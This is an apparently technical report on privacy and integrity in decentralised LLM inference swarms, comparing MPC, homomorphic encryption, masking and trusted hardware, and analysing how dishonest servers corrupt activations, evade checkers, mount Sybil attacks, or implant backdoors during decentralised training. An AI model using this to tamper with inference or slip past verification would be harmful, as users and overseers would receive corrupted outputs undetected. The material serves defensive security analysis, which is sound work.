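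In ordinary inference, matrix multiplications take most of the time. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) points out that under cryptography, other operations take most of it. *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models* (Pal, 2025) cites figures from one MPC system in which GELU needed about 4 times as much communication as the matrix multiplications, and softmax about 15 times as much.

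### Minutes per token

The best-known results for a model of useful size are for Llama-7B. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports about five minutes per token for one MPC system and about eight for another, BumbleBee, running on ordinary processors. Pal gives a figure of around two minutes per token for the best systems with an ideal network. A gaming card can run Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, at 39 tokens per second without protection, so these systems are roughly 5,000 to 19,000 times slower.

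Newer systems reduce communication between servers by preparing more in advance. In *FuseFSS*, by Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), the two servers reveal a value only after adding a random mask hidden from both. Each server then uses a special key to compute its share of a comparison without further messages. The masks can't be reused, because subtracting one masked value from another with the same mask would reveal the difference between the originals.

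This makes the preparation very large. For BERT-large, an older model with about 340 million parameters, one inference takes about 3 seconds and uses 2.4 GB of traffic and 37 GB of one-time keys. At 100 Mbit/s, the speed expected of Petals servers, the traffic would take over three minutes to send and the keys another 49 minutes. Older systems sent more. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* lists about 60 GB for BOLT and 285 GB for Iron, both built around BERT-type models.

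Network delay is also an obstacle. If each block needed only 20 sequential exchanges, a 70-block model would spend 70 seconds per token waiting on a network with 50 milliseconds of delay per exchange. Adding servers doesn't speed up inference. In one test in *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five made inference 3.7 times slower, even without network delay.

Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for private inference, including ones based on homomorphic encryption. The largest model that any of them had run under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth of BLOOM's size. For models with about 70 billion, the researchers project minutes to hours of computing per token, and terabytes of communication for the one-time setup. They also found that published speeds are very hard to compare, because only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems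 had been tested under matching conditions. In 49 of the 62 papers, better cryptographic protocols contributed to the reported speedup, but always alongside changes in the model, the hardware or which overheads were counted.

### Who keeps the servers apart?

In MPC with two servers, the servers can read everything by adding their shares together, so privacy depends on their owners not colluding. Ma and colleagues assume that at most one server is dishonest and that a separate dealer prepares the keys. The dealer knows the masks, so it mustn't collude with a server either.

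Two competing companies could agree by contract not to combine their secret shares, and both would risk their reputations by breaking the agreement. An open swarm lacks these safeguards, because one person may run both servers under different names.

Choosing servers at random helps to some extent. If one person owns 5% of a large swarm, both members of a random pair belong to that person only once in 400 times. But if the model is too large for one machine, each stage of the chain needs its own pair, and one compromised pair is enough to expose the prompt, since activations reveal it at almost any depth. With 22 stages, this happens in about 5% of requests, whereas an ordinary chain of 22 machines includes at least one of that person's machines in about two in three requests. If the person owns 30% of the swarm, the share of MPC requests exposed rises to 87%.

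These estimates also assume that each pair re-randomizes its shares before passing them on. Otherwise, server A in one pair and server B in the next could combine their shares of the same activation.

Most MPC systems don't protect integrity. If server B in the example returns 43 instead of 42, the client gets 90 instead of 89 and can't tell. The 2025 survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* notes that these systems generally assume semi-honest participants and cope less well with malicious ones. Some protocols detect such changes, but they add to the already high overhead.

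### Computing on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) prevents servers from learning the client's data by colluding. The client encrypts its data with a secret key, the servers compute on the encrypted numbers, and only the client can decrypt the result. Someone who owned every server in a chain would have only encrypted activations.

A toy version with remainders after division by 1,000 shows how this is possible. The client's secret key is 7. To encrypt the number 5, the client

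1. multiplies it by 10, which gives 50
2. picks a random number, say 31, and a small random error, say 1
3. sends the pair (31, 31 × 7 + 50 + 1), which is (31, 268).

To decrypt the pair, the client subtracts 31 × 7 from 268. This leaves 51, which rounds to 50, so the number was 5. The client encrypts 3 with a random number of 58 and an error of −2, which gives (58, 434). A server that doesn't know the key can add the two pairs to get (89, 702). The client calculates 702 − 89 × 7 = 79, rounds this to 80 and gets 8, the sum of 5 and 3.

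Anyone could break this version by trying all 1,000 possible keys. Real schemes use keys made of a thousand or more numbers, and their security depends on how hard it is to work out the key from many noisy equations like these.

The errors are necessary for security, but they grow with every calculation. Multiplying a pair by 3 triples its error, and multiplying two encrypted numbers together uses up the available precision much faster. After a limited number of multiplications in a row, the server has to refresh the encrypted data with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

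Encryption also makes the data much larger. With the settings used in *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), one ciphertext (a block of encrypted data) holds up to 32,768 numbers and can take up about 29 MB. Unencrypted, the same numbers would take up 66 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Each activation for a single Llama-3-8B token has only 4,096 numbers, so without clever packing it would fill an eighth of a ciphertext.

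As in MPC, the non-linear steps are the hardest. The most common scheme for language models, CKKS, supports little besides addition, multiplication and moving numbers around within a ciphertext. Yu and colleagues found that non-linear steps took more than 70% of the time needed to generate a token. Computing a reciprocal, 1/*x*, took over 40 seconds on a server processor because the method repeats many multiplications and needs frequent bootstrapping. They cut this to about 5 seconds by switching to a second encryption scheme that can look up values in a table.

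### How fast is encrypted inference?

Several groups have run Llama-3-8B under FHE. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and Fan, Chen and colleagues' paper on their open-source system Themis (2026) report how long it takes to process a 128-token prompt. Yu and colleagues measured how long it takes to generate one new token after a text of 512 to 8,000 tokens.

| System | Task | Hardware | Time |
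|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFHE | 128-token prompt | one H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| TurboFHE | 128-token prompt | eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| TurboFHE | 128-token prompt | one RTX 4090 | 133.1 seconds |
| TurboFHE | 128-token prompt | eight RTX 4090s | 35.5 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | 128-token prompt | one H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| ROSETTA | one new token | one A100 | 5.2–6.8 minutes |
| ROSETTA | one new token | server processor | 2.3–2.5 hours |

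A token takes 5.2 minutes, about 12,000 times as long as with Mistral 7B on an unprotected gaming card. If this time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, BLOOM would need about two hours per token on an A100.

TurboFHE processes a whole prompt faster than ROSETTA generates a single token, partly because a longer text makes better use of each ciphertext and partly because the software and hardware differ. For short texts, it might currently be faster to rerun TurboFHE on the entire text for every new token than to keep an encrypted attention cache.

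Such figures depend heavily on the setup. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) reported that an earlier system, *Cachemir*, took less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on a GPU. When the ROSETTA researchers, some of whom had also worked on Cachemir, rebuilt it in their own software, it took 8.2 to 9.8 minutes.

FHE suits slow home connections better than MPC does. A 29 MB ciphertext takes 2.3 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s, while the computation takes minutes. Servers could pass ciphertexts along a chain as they now pass activations. Sharing the work within a block is less promising, since eight RTX 4090s in one machine were only 3.7 times as fast as one.

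The client normally decrypts the final activation, picks the next token and encrypts it for the next step, so it has to stay online. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a way for the server to pick the token under encryption, without learning which one it picked. Having the client pick instead saved only 2.2% of the server's time per token, and the client had to stay online for 4.72 hours to generate 16 tokens (about 18 minutes each) with GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards.

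### What encryption doesn't guarantee

The output under FHE can differ from the model's normal output because the server uses approximations. On four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, ROSETTA raised perplexity by 1.4% on average. PEGASUS, which uses simpler lookup tables, raised it by 116%, enough to make the text incoherent according to Yu and colleagues. The approximations are accurate only within certain ranges of inputs. Fan and colleagues chose these ranges using sample texts and added safety margins, but they acknowledge that the samples can't guarantee every prompt will stay within range.

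A more serious problem is that the server's owner can run a different calculation. Fan and colleagues explicitly assume a server that follows the protocol. If the owner switched to a smaller model to save money, the client could still decrypt the result and would get a plausible but worse reply. Anyone running a volunteer network would therefore need a separate way to check the calculation.

Encryption also doesn't hide the length of the text. Fan and colleagues treat prompt length and running time as public, and Das and colleagues find that researchers working on private inference often ignore such leaks.

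### Leaving the difficult steps to the client

Many private inference systems also try to protect a company's secret model from the user. A swarm with open weights doesn't need this protection, so the client can do the non-linear steps itself and send only the large matrix multiplications to servers.

In *CipherGenome* (2026), which runs a model that analyses DNA, the client encrypts its data for the multiplications, decrypts the results, and computes the steps in between exactly. The prompt stays secret even if all the servers collude. The system needs two exchanges per layer and sends 8.94 MB per token, which would take 0.7 seconds at 100 Mbit/s.

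Like Huang and colleagues' method, *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) uses removable masks instead of encryption. Calculating what the client must subtract afterwards normally takes as much work as the original multiplication. *Maverick* avoids this by building each mask from a few randomly chosen columns of a public matrix *G*. Anyone can compute *MG* in advance, where *M* is the weight matrix, so the client only has to combine the matching columns of *MG*. *G* has more columns than an activation has numbers, so the masks aren't limited to a few directions, as Huang and colleagues' published masks are. Privacy depends on the assumption that the masks look random to anyone who doesn't know which columns the client chose.

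Maverick also checks the server's results, so it is one of the few systems to offer both confidentiality and integrity. With Qwen2.5-72B, the trusted side took only 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, excluding mask preparation. But this test used H200 data-centre GPUs joined by NVLink. The masked mode needs a round trip for each matrix multiplication, or for each group that the client can send together. If a block needs four successive round trips, 80 blocks need 320, which would take 16 seconds per token at 50 milliseconds each.

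That is slow, but far faster than FHE. Storage could be a bigger problem for home users. *MG* is larger than *M*, so a client that keeps these matrices for every layer needs more space than the model itself. It can't fetch just the columns it needs from the server, because that would reveal the mask. The client also has to compute attention and store the attention cache. Merbaum and colleagues therefore recommend the masked mode for data centres, where a trusted GPU could send work to untrusted ones nearby.

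### Hardware that keeps its owner out

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the server compute on ordinary, unencrypted numbers inside a protected part of the machine. It combines three measures.

- **Isolation.** The processor stops all other software, including the operating system, from reading the protected program's memory.
- **Memory encryption.** The processor encrypts data before writing it to the memory chips, so someone who reads those chips gets only ciphertext.
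- **Attestation.** The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that can be traced back to the manufacturer.

Before sending a prompt, the client checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the program it expects. It then sets up an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected program. If the hash also covers the model's parameters, the client knows which model is running. A TEE can therefore provide integrity as well as confidentiality, as long as the hardware works as the manufacturer promises.

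Confidential GPUs extend this protection from the main processor to the graphics card and encrypt data sent between the two. The overhead is low. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks in which TEEs added less than 7% overhead. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called PipeLLM keeps throughput loss below 20% for models with 13 to 175 billion parameters.

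Without a confidential GPU, the main processor has to do all the computation. In *SpliTEE* (2026), two small models ran about 14 times slower inside Intel TDX, a TEE for server processors, than on an unprotected GPU. They ran 13 times slower on the same processor without TDX, so almost all of the slowdown comes from not using a GPU.

In a chain of servers, every machine that handles readable activations would need a TEE. If only the first and last servers had one, the servers in between could still recover the prompt from the activations.

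### When the owner can open the machine

Huang and colleagues' TEE-based system is not designed to protect against physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. They call this exclusion standard practice. It is reasonable when the machines belong to a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and would lose customers if it tampered with them. It is less reasonable when a volunteer keeps the server at home and can take as long as they like to open it.

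In October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM needed about $50 of parts and worked against Intel's and AMD's TEEs on machines with DDR4 memory. WireTap attacked Intel's SGX, also on DDR4, for under $1,000. TEE.fail extended the approach to newer machines with DDR5 and to Intel TDX, at a similar cost.

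WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic memory encryption, in which writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. By watching for these repetitions while the processor signs something, an attacker can work out secret keys, including the ones used for attestation. Someone with an attestation key can sign a false statement that a program is running inside a TEE when it is running on an unprotected machine. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines Nvidia's confidential GPUs, which depend on the main processor's attestation. The client's check would succeed even though the machine's owner could read every activation.

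Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to prevent such physical attacks. That may be acceptable to the companies' cloud customers, but a swarm's users need protection from the owner of each machine, who has physical access to it. Attestation also doesn't normally show where a machine is, so a client can't tell whether it is in a guarded data centre or someone's garage.

Most volunteers couldn't offer attestation. Nvidia provides confidential computing on data-centre GPUs from the H100 onwards, but not on its GeForce gaming cards. Intel TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, are features of server processors, and Intel has dropped the older SGX from its newer desktop chips. Lin and colleagues note that even in data centres, many existing accelerators lack built-in security. Petals doesn't require attestation, and a swarm that did would have to turn away the gaming computers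 it was designed to use.

Some blockchain networks rely on TEEs run by independent operators. WireTap examined two of them, Phala and Secret Network, and showed that an extracted key could expose data the hardware was supposed to keep secret. These networks process transactions rather than splitting language models, but they also need the hardware to protect data from the person who owns it.

### The options compared

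| Method | Who must be trusted | What stays hidden from servers | Is the output checked? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with two servers | both owners not to collude, and whoever prepares the keys | prompt and reply, but not their length | usually not | about 2–8 minutes per token for Llama-7B |
| FHE | nobody for confidentiality, but every server for integrity | prompt and reply, but not their length | no | about 5–7 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on an A100 |
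| Masked multiplication (Maverick) | nobody, if the client prepares its own masks | prompt and reply, but not their length | yes | 19–27 milliseconds per token on the trusted side, plus masks, over very fast links |
| TEE in a guarded data centre | the chip's manufacturer and the data centre's operator | prompt and reply, but not their length | yes, through attestation | under 7% to under 20% |
| TEE in a volunteer's home | the manufacturer and the volunteer | nothing, if the volunteer extracts the attestation key | not if the volunteer extracts the key | similar overhead, but needs server hardware |

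## How can a dishonest machine corrupt the output, and what do repeated runs and penalties catch?

Most methods that hide a prompt from a server don't stop the server's owner from returning a wrong result. Owners who receive ordinary activations can do the same, since a Petals client accepts any vector of the right length. The table lists the main ways owners can corrupt the output.

| What the server does | Why its owner might want this | What the user notices |
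|---|---|---|
| returns made-up numbers | to earn rewards without running the GPU | usually nonsense |
| skips some of its blocks | to save computing time | worse text, or very little |
| uses more heavily compressed weights | to fit more blocks on one card | slightly worse text |
| alters activations deliberately | to change an answer or cut it short | possibly nothing unusual |
| delays or drops requests | to disrupt the service | a slow or interrupted reply |

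Skipped blocks are harder to notice than made-up numbers. Each transformer block adds its result to the vector it received, so a server that returns its input unchanged still sends activations that later blocks can use. Compressing the weights is subtler than skipping blocks. 4-bit weights take half the memory of 8-bit weights, so an owner paid per block could fit more blocks on the same card and almost double their income.

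Petals ran BLOOM at about one token per second, so a single server that waits an extra second before each answer halves the speed of the chain. The client looks for a replacement only when a request fails, so a slow server that always answers before the request times out stays in the chain.

A server that alters activations only while the model processes the prompt can influence every token of the reply, even if it calculates correctly afterward. This is because later servers compute keys and values from the altered activations and keep them in their attention caches.

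### How much damage one server can do

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, measured this with three open models of 27 to 31 billion parameters. They divided each model among five servers, one of them dishonest. The dishonest server changed the activations it sent on by less than 1% to try to make the model stop before answering. Rounding causes differences of about this size between honest servers with different types of GPU.

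With honest servers, the models succeeded at 71–98% of the mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks. With the dishonest server, the average success rate fell to 3%, and 92% of replies ended within 30 tokens. Random changes of the same size as the dishonest server's made almost no difference. In a separate test on mathematics problems, accuracy was below 7% wherever the dishonest server was in the chain.

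The researchers also tried four programs that check activations against reference values. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and checker, the checker never identified the dishonest server, even though the researchers had applied its test at exactly the right place. Some checkers accepted the altered activations. Others detected a problem only further down the chain, where they implicated an honest server or no server at all. One checker also rejected most of the honest runs for two of the models. These failures are a problem for any scheme that relies on penalties, because penalties require identifying the dishonest server.

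The experiment covered only sabotage that left a reply missing, which users would notice immediately. A changed dose in a medical answer or an unsafe line in a program would be much harder to notice. Shi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that small deviations at each layer can steer a network's output towards any target, but they didn't test how reliably a server could do this with a real model.

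In training, false activations can also damage the model. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) describes two simple attacks, in which one stage reverses the sign of its activations or replaces its gradients with random numbers. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes how a middle stage that never receives the text can implant hidden behaviour. Petals servers don't update their parameters, so an attacker could influence only the small set of parameters that the client trains.

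### What a checksum shows

The checksums (hashes) that Borzunov and colleagues suggested for Petals only show whether the client and the next server received the same activations. If the third server in a chain sends the same false activations to the client and the fourth server, the checksums match. They differ only if there is a transmission error or the third server sends different activations to each recipient.

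A mismatch doesn't show which server is at fault either. The third server may have sent two versions, or the fourth may have reported a false hash. If both have the same owner, the fourth can report the hash that the client expects no matter what it received.

Matching checksums still help with later checks because they support the client's record of what each honest server received. The client can send the same input to another server with the same blocks and compare the outputs. To prove the fault to anyone else, the client would also need the server's digital signature on its output. Otherwise, the server's owner could claim that the client had invented the output.

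### How one owner can attract more traffic

A server that returns made-up numbers doesn't need a GPU, so one cheap computer can pretend to be many servers under different names. This is called a Sybil attack. If someone adds 100 false servers to a swarm of 100 honest ones, a randomly chosen chain of ten servers will have no false ones in only about 1 in 1,000 requests (0.5¹⁰).

Petals clients prefer servers that are close and fast, but they rely on the speed that each server's owner reports. Suppose an honest server is 20 milliseconds away and needs 8 milliseconds for each of its ten blocks, so it adds 100 milliseconds per token. If a dishonest server at the same distance claims to run the same ten blocks at 1 millisecond each, the client expects it to add only 30 milliseconds and chooses it. Timing the replies wouldn't expose the lie, because a server that skips the calculation really can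 reply that fast.

False throughput figures can also drive honest servers away from a block, because the load-balancing rule sends servers to blocks with less reported throughput. An owner who claims 1,000 tokens per second for one block could become its only host, and every chain in the swarm would then have to pass through their machine.

One remedy is to make new identities earn trust. *HadAgent* (Jimenez, Weatherspoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which other machines check every result from a newcomer, while machines with a good record can answer users immediately. In a prototype, dishonest machines were excluded within two rounds and honest ones earned trusted status within five. An owner could therefore compute honestly for five rounds and then cheat. The network keeps monitoring trusted machines, but the user may act on a false answer before the network detects it.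 The design also assumes that honest machines produce identical outputs and that most of the "master" machines, which evaluate the results, are honest.

### Breaking into an honest owner's machine

An attacker may not need their own servers if the software on other people's servers has flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes such a flaw in llama.cpp, the tool on which Mesh LLM builds. Versions before b8492 failed to check some of the data that arrived through the interface for remote machines. Anyone who could connect to that interface could, without logging in, read and change the program's memory and run their own code on the computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026), the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

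VulnCheck's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* describes a separate flaw in the same interface with similar consequences. It affects versions before b8585, so the update that fixed the first flaw did not fix this one. Neither entry covers Mesh LLM itself, and an attacker would need to reach the vulnerable interface.

An intruder who breaks into a server could copy its activations or return false ones under the owner's name. Users would then trust the false results because of the owner's good reputation, and any penalty would fall on the owner instead of the intruder.

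According to the Petals README, hosting a server doesn't allow others to run custom code on the volunteer's computer. But a programming error can defeat such a restriction, as the llama.cpp flaws show. Petals has had no numbered release since 2023, so its volunteers can't count on a quick repair if somebody finds a similar flaw.

### Comparing several runs

In 2023, Borzunov and colleagues suggested that clients could run their data through several separate chains of servers at once and compare the outputs. How much this helps depends on how many servers are dishonest. If 10% are, a random chain of ten servers has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being all honest.

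With two chains, at least one is wholly honest 58% of the time. If their outputs differ, the client knows that something is wrong, but not which output to believe. A third chain allows a majority vote, but at least two of the three are wholly honest only 28% of the time. This is less often than a single chain is, because each chain is more likely than not to contain a dishonest server.

The client can use the same 30 servers more effectively by comparing results after every stage. It sends the same activations to three servers that hold the same blocks, accepts the output on which at least two agree, and sends that output to the next three. At least two of three servers are honest 97.2% of the time, so all ten stages have an honest majority about 75% of the time (0.972¹⁰). Comparing results at each stage also shows which server disagreed.

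The table compares these arrangements for a model split into ten stages. The last column gives the probability that no dishonest server receives any activations.

| Arrangement | Servers used | Honest chain or majority | No dishonest server involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 10 | 35% | 35% |
| Three separate chains | 30 | 28% | 4% |
| Three servers at each stage | 30 | 75% | 4% |
| Five servers at each stage | 50 | 92% | 0.5% |

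These figures assume that the client picks servers at random and notices every false result. Honest machines round slightly differently, so the client has to tolerate small differences, and the changes that Shi and colleagues tested were small enough to pass as rounding differences. The client also has to send the same tokens through every chain and compare activations instead of finished texts, because two honest runs that pick tokens at random will soon diverge.

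Repeated runs are less reliable when dishonest servers collude. If those servers belong to unconnected people, their false outputs will probably differ, so two matching outputs are good evidence that the result is correct, even without a guaranteed honest majority. If one person owns all the dishonest servers, they can make two corrupted chains agree and outvote the honest one. With three separate chains per request, that person would have a machine in at least two of them in 72% of requests.

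Repetition also needs spare servers. Three runs take three times the computing power of one, and every block must have several independent hosts. In the Petals developers' load-balancing test, the servers online during the quietest hours could hold little more than one copy of the model, so a second chain would have been impossible.

### Validators that pose as users

Borzunov and colleagues also suggested in 2023 that a few validators send test requests to servers and ban those that answer incorrectly. If a server cheats on 5% of requests, the probability that it cheats on at least one of 60 independent tests is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If it cheats on 1%, the validators need about 300 tests to be equally sure.

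Cheating less often delays the first failed test, but it doesn't change the average number of replies corrupted before then. Suppose 1% of all requests come from validators and the server can't recognize them. On average, 99 of its false answers go to real users before one goes to a validator, whether it cheats on one request in 20 or one in 1,000. That many false answers may be acceptable if the owner is just saving electricity, but not if one altered reply is enough to cause serious harm. *SENTINEL* (2026) raises a similar objection to random checks in training, where some attacks can do their damage within a few steps.

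The tests also have to look like real users' requests. A server's owner can see a client's internet address and the timing and length of its messages, and the owner of the first server can read the text. If an owner can recognize nine tests out of ten and answers those correctly, only six of 60 tests can reveal cheating, and the chance of catching an owner who cheats on 5% of requests falls from 95% to 26%. Validators would have to use varied addresses and realistic conversations, with pauses and follow-up questions.

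Validators also need to know the right answer to each test. A validator can compute the answer once and reuse the test on every server that runs the same blocks of the model, but server owners who share information will soon recognize it. Computing a new answer each time avoids this, but takes about as much computing as the server's own work.

Random tests offer little protection against a server that cheats only on particular subjects. An owner who wants to change answers about one company can leave all other answers alone, and the validators would have to ask about that company to notice. Even if they catch the cheating, a ban applies only to one identity, and the owner can return the same day if a new one costs nothing.

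### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit gives the server's owner something to lose. In the scheme that Borzunov and colleagues proposed in 2022, a client who suspects an error can claim the deposit, and so can a "bounty hunter" who sends requests in the hope of finding one. The client has to compare the hashes that the server publishes with the data the client sent and received. Otherwise, the server could publish the hash of a correct output and send the client a false output.

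For someone who cares only about money, cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × *d* × *C* > *g*

where *p* is the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that the audit detects the cheating, *C* the deposit and *g* the gain from cheating once. If cheating saves $0.001 and auditors check 1% of requests without ever missing a false result, the deposit must exceed $0.10. If they miss half of the false results, it must exceed $0.20.

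That is affordable, but the deposit also has to cover everything the owner can save by cheating before a verdict arrives. If the owner handles 1,000 requests in that time and cheats on all of them, the savings are $1. An audit will almost certainly catch at least one, but losing a $0.10 deposit would still leave a profit of $0.90, so the deposit would have to exceed $1.

The required deposit becomes unrealistic when cheating gains someone more than a saving on electricity. If they would earn $100 by changing an answer, a 1% audit rate requires a deposit of $10,000. Deposits can therefore discourage laziness much more easily than deliberate manipulation.

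Lin and Zhang, who use a worker's unpaid earnings as the deposit, calculate how many audits this takes. With payments held for seven days and a detection rate of 90%, repeating about one job per worker every three days is enough, including a safety factor of two. For a worker with 2,000 jobs a day, that is about one job in 6,300. Newcomers have no unpaid earnings to lose, so auditors always check their first job, then check later jobs less and less often. At 2,000 jobs a day, a new identity goes through about 21 audits before its unpaid earnings reach their normal level. This removes the advantage of starting again under another name, although someone who wants to disrupt the network could keep creating identities to waste the auditors' time.

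Larger deposits can't make up for auditors who falsely accuse too many honest workers. To deter a worker who could save nearly the whole payment by cheating, the average loss per dishonest job must be at least one payment. If auditors detect 90% of cheating but also condemn 1% of the honest jobs they check, an honest worker loses on average at least one ninetieth of a payment per job, or about 1.1% of their income. Raising the deposit or lowering the audit rate doesn't help, because either one changes both losses in the same proportion. If honest workers accept a loss of at most 1%, as Lin and Zhang assume in their example, no audit rate works unless auditors condemn at most 0.9% of the honest jobs they check.

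This will be harder in a split model. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the checker blamed honest servers for errors that began earlier in the chain. Penalties based on such mistakes could drive away the people who run those servers, whom the network needs.

### When the auditors cheat

*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) warns that dishonest evaluators can bias the result even if every machine running the model is honest. It considers evaluators who raise some scores, lower others or cheat only occasionally.

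Many networks therefore use several auditors. In *EigenAI* (2026), a few randomly chosen verifiers can repeat a job as an inexpensive check without penalties. A formal dispute goes to a committee in which members with larger deposits have more votes. If members with at least two thirds of the votes agree that the output was false, the challengers and verifiers receive part of the server's deposit. This rewards them for finding errors, but also gives them a reason to report false ones. A group with two thirds of the votes could convict an honest server and share part of its deposit. A group with more than one third could block the conviction of a dishonest server.

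*VeriLLM* (2025) also punishes verifiers who disagree with the accepted result, and gives a formula for how many are needed to settle a dispute. For a probability of error of at most *ξ*, the number must exceed

ln(1/*ξ*) / (2(*r*(1 − *μ*) − ½)²)

where *r* is the share of honest verifiers and *μ* is the largest probability that an honest result falls outside the permitted tolerance. If *μ* and *ξ* are both 1%, the formula gives 28 verifiers when 80% are honest, but 261 when only 60% are. It treats each verifier's honesty as independent of the others'. If one person controls many of them, adding more from the same pool may just add more of that person's votes.

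### Every extra check can add a reader

Repeated runs improve integrity but weaken confidentiality. With three servers at each stage, an honest majority at every stage is about twice as likely as a fully honest chain with one server per stage, but the probability that no dishonest server receives the user's data falls from 35% to 4%. These probabilities include servers late in the chain because the attack by Qu and colleagues also works from there.

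Large committees are worse because they are more likely to include a dishonest verifier. If 20% of verifiers are dishonest and a committee of 28 repeats a calculation, all 28 are honest in only about one in 500 disputes. EigenAI's verifiers run inside trusted hardware, which may keep the machines' owners from reading the text, but this protection is weaker if the owners can open the machines.

Validators that send their own tests don't need users' data, but workers may recognize the tests. Lin and Zhang avoid that problem by auditing real jobs, selected at random only after the worker has delivered the result. The worker can't tell in advance which jobs will be audited, but the auditor has to receive the user's prompt. When strangers do the checking, it is difficult to keep prompts private and also make the tests unrecognizable.

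The client could instead check some of the work itself. A Petals client already has the activations that went into and came out of each server. After a conversation, it could download the blocks of one randomly chosen server and run that server's inputs for the whole text through them in a single pass. At 8 bits, a BLOOM block is about 2.5 GB, which takes a little over three minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s. With ten servers, each would have a 10% chance of being checked, and no one else would see the conversation. The check would come too late to prevent a false answer, but the client could warn the user and avoid that server in future.

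## Can a machine prove that it computed its layers correctly?

A client can check a server's calculation by repeating it and comparing the two results. Comparing hashes would be simplest, but it would flag honest servers as cheating. Two GPUs that correctly run the same blocks on the same input often get slightly different numbers, and a change in the last digit of one number gives a completely different hash.

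The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits after every step. Then (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the type of card, the software and the number of requests it is processing together. The differences are tiny, but one occasionally changes which token gets the highest score, and the two replies diverge from then on.

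A network can deal with this by forcing all honest machines to produce identical numbers, or by accepting numbers that are close enough.

### Identical results

*EigenAI* describes a network in which every honest machine running a given request produces the same bytes. Each request fixes the GPU type, driver version, exact software package and random seed, and the network's own GPU programs always add numbers in the same order. One honest rerun can therefore expose a false result, and because the bytes must match exactly, an altered activation can't hide within a numerical tolerance. Machines rerun a job only when someone challenges it, so normal operation adds little overhead to ordinary inference.

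This suits a data centre full of H100s better than a swarm of mixed GPUs, where checking a chain would require a second machine with a matching GPU for every server. CPUs could provide a common reference, but according to *EigenAI*, deterministic execution is 10 to 100 times slower on them than on a GPU.

Integer arithmetic avoids the dependence on one type of card, because integers add up to the same total in any order. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaced every floating-point step of several Qwen models with integer arithmetic. This changes the models a little. With Qwen2.5-32B, the highest-scoring token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text, and perplexity was 8.3% higher. Two newer Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

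### Close enough

TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues published in 2025, is a locality-sensitive hash. It gives similar activations similar fingerprints, so it accepts small differences. According to *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the server encodes its final activations as a polynomial, and a verifier reruns the model to check whether its own activations fit the polynomial. The fingerprint takes up little storage, but the verifier needs the weights, the user's text and a GPU large enough for the model.

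Whether the check works then depends on the size of the tolerance. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's output scores move under honest and dishonest conditions. They ran three-token sequences through small Llama and Qwen models and added up the absolute differences across all the scores. The first row of the table gives the largest difference under honest conditions, and the other rows give the smallest under dishonest conditions.

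| What differs between the two runs | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the batch size | 4 | 11 |
| One training step on a single example | 471 | 1,090 |
| Slightly simplified weight matrices | 834 | 7,223 |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model from the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, which easily separates the two groups, so a server that secretly compresses its weights would stand out. But only the batch size varied in the honest runs, so a swarm with many types of GPU might need a wider tolerance.

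The dishonest runs also include only cheating meant to save money. Someone who wants to change a reply can look for alterations that stay below the threshold, which limits the size of a deviation even though the harm depends mostly on its direction. The sabotage by Shi and colleagues needed only tiny alterations.

Checking each server separately, instead of only the final output, lets a verifier use a tighter tolerance, which leaves less room for undetected errors. The verifier reruns the server's blocks on the activations it received and compares the result with what the server returned. The tolerance then has to cover rounding differences from only a few blocks, rather than all those that build up along the chain.

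### Committing before the questions come

A rerun takes as much computation as the original. Commitments allow a check that takes less. The server first fixes all its intermediate values, then reveals a few that the client picks at random.

The usual tool is a Merkle tree. Suppose a server has computed four values: 0.2, 0.7, −0.1 and 0.5.

1. It hashes each value, which gives *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄.
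2. It hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄.
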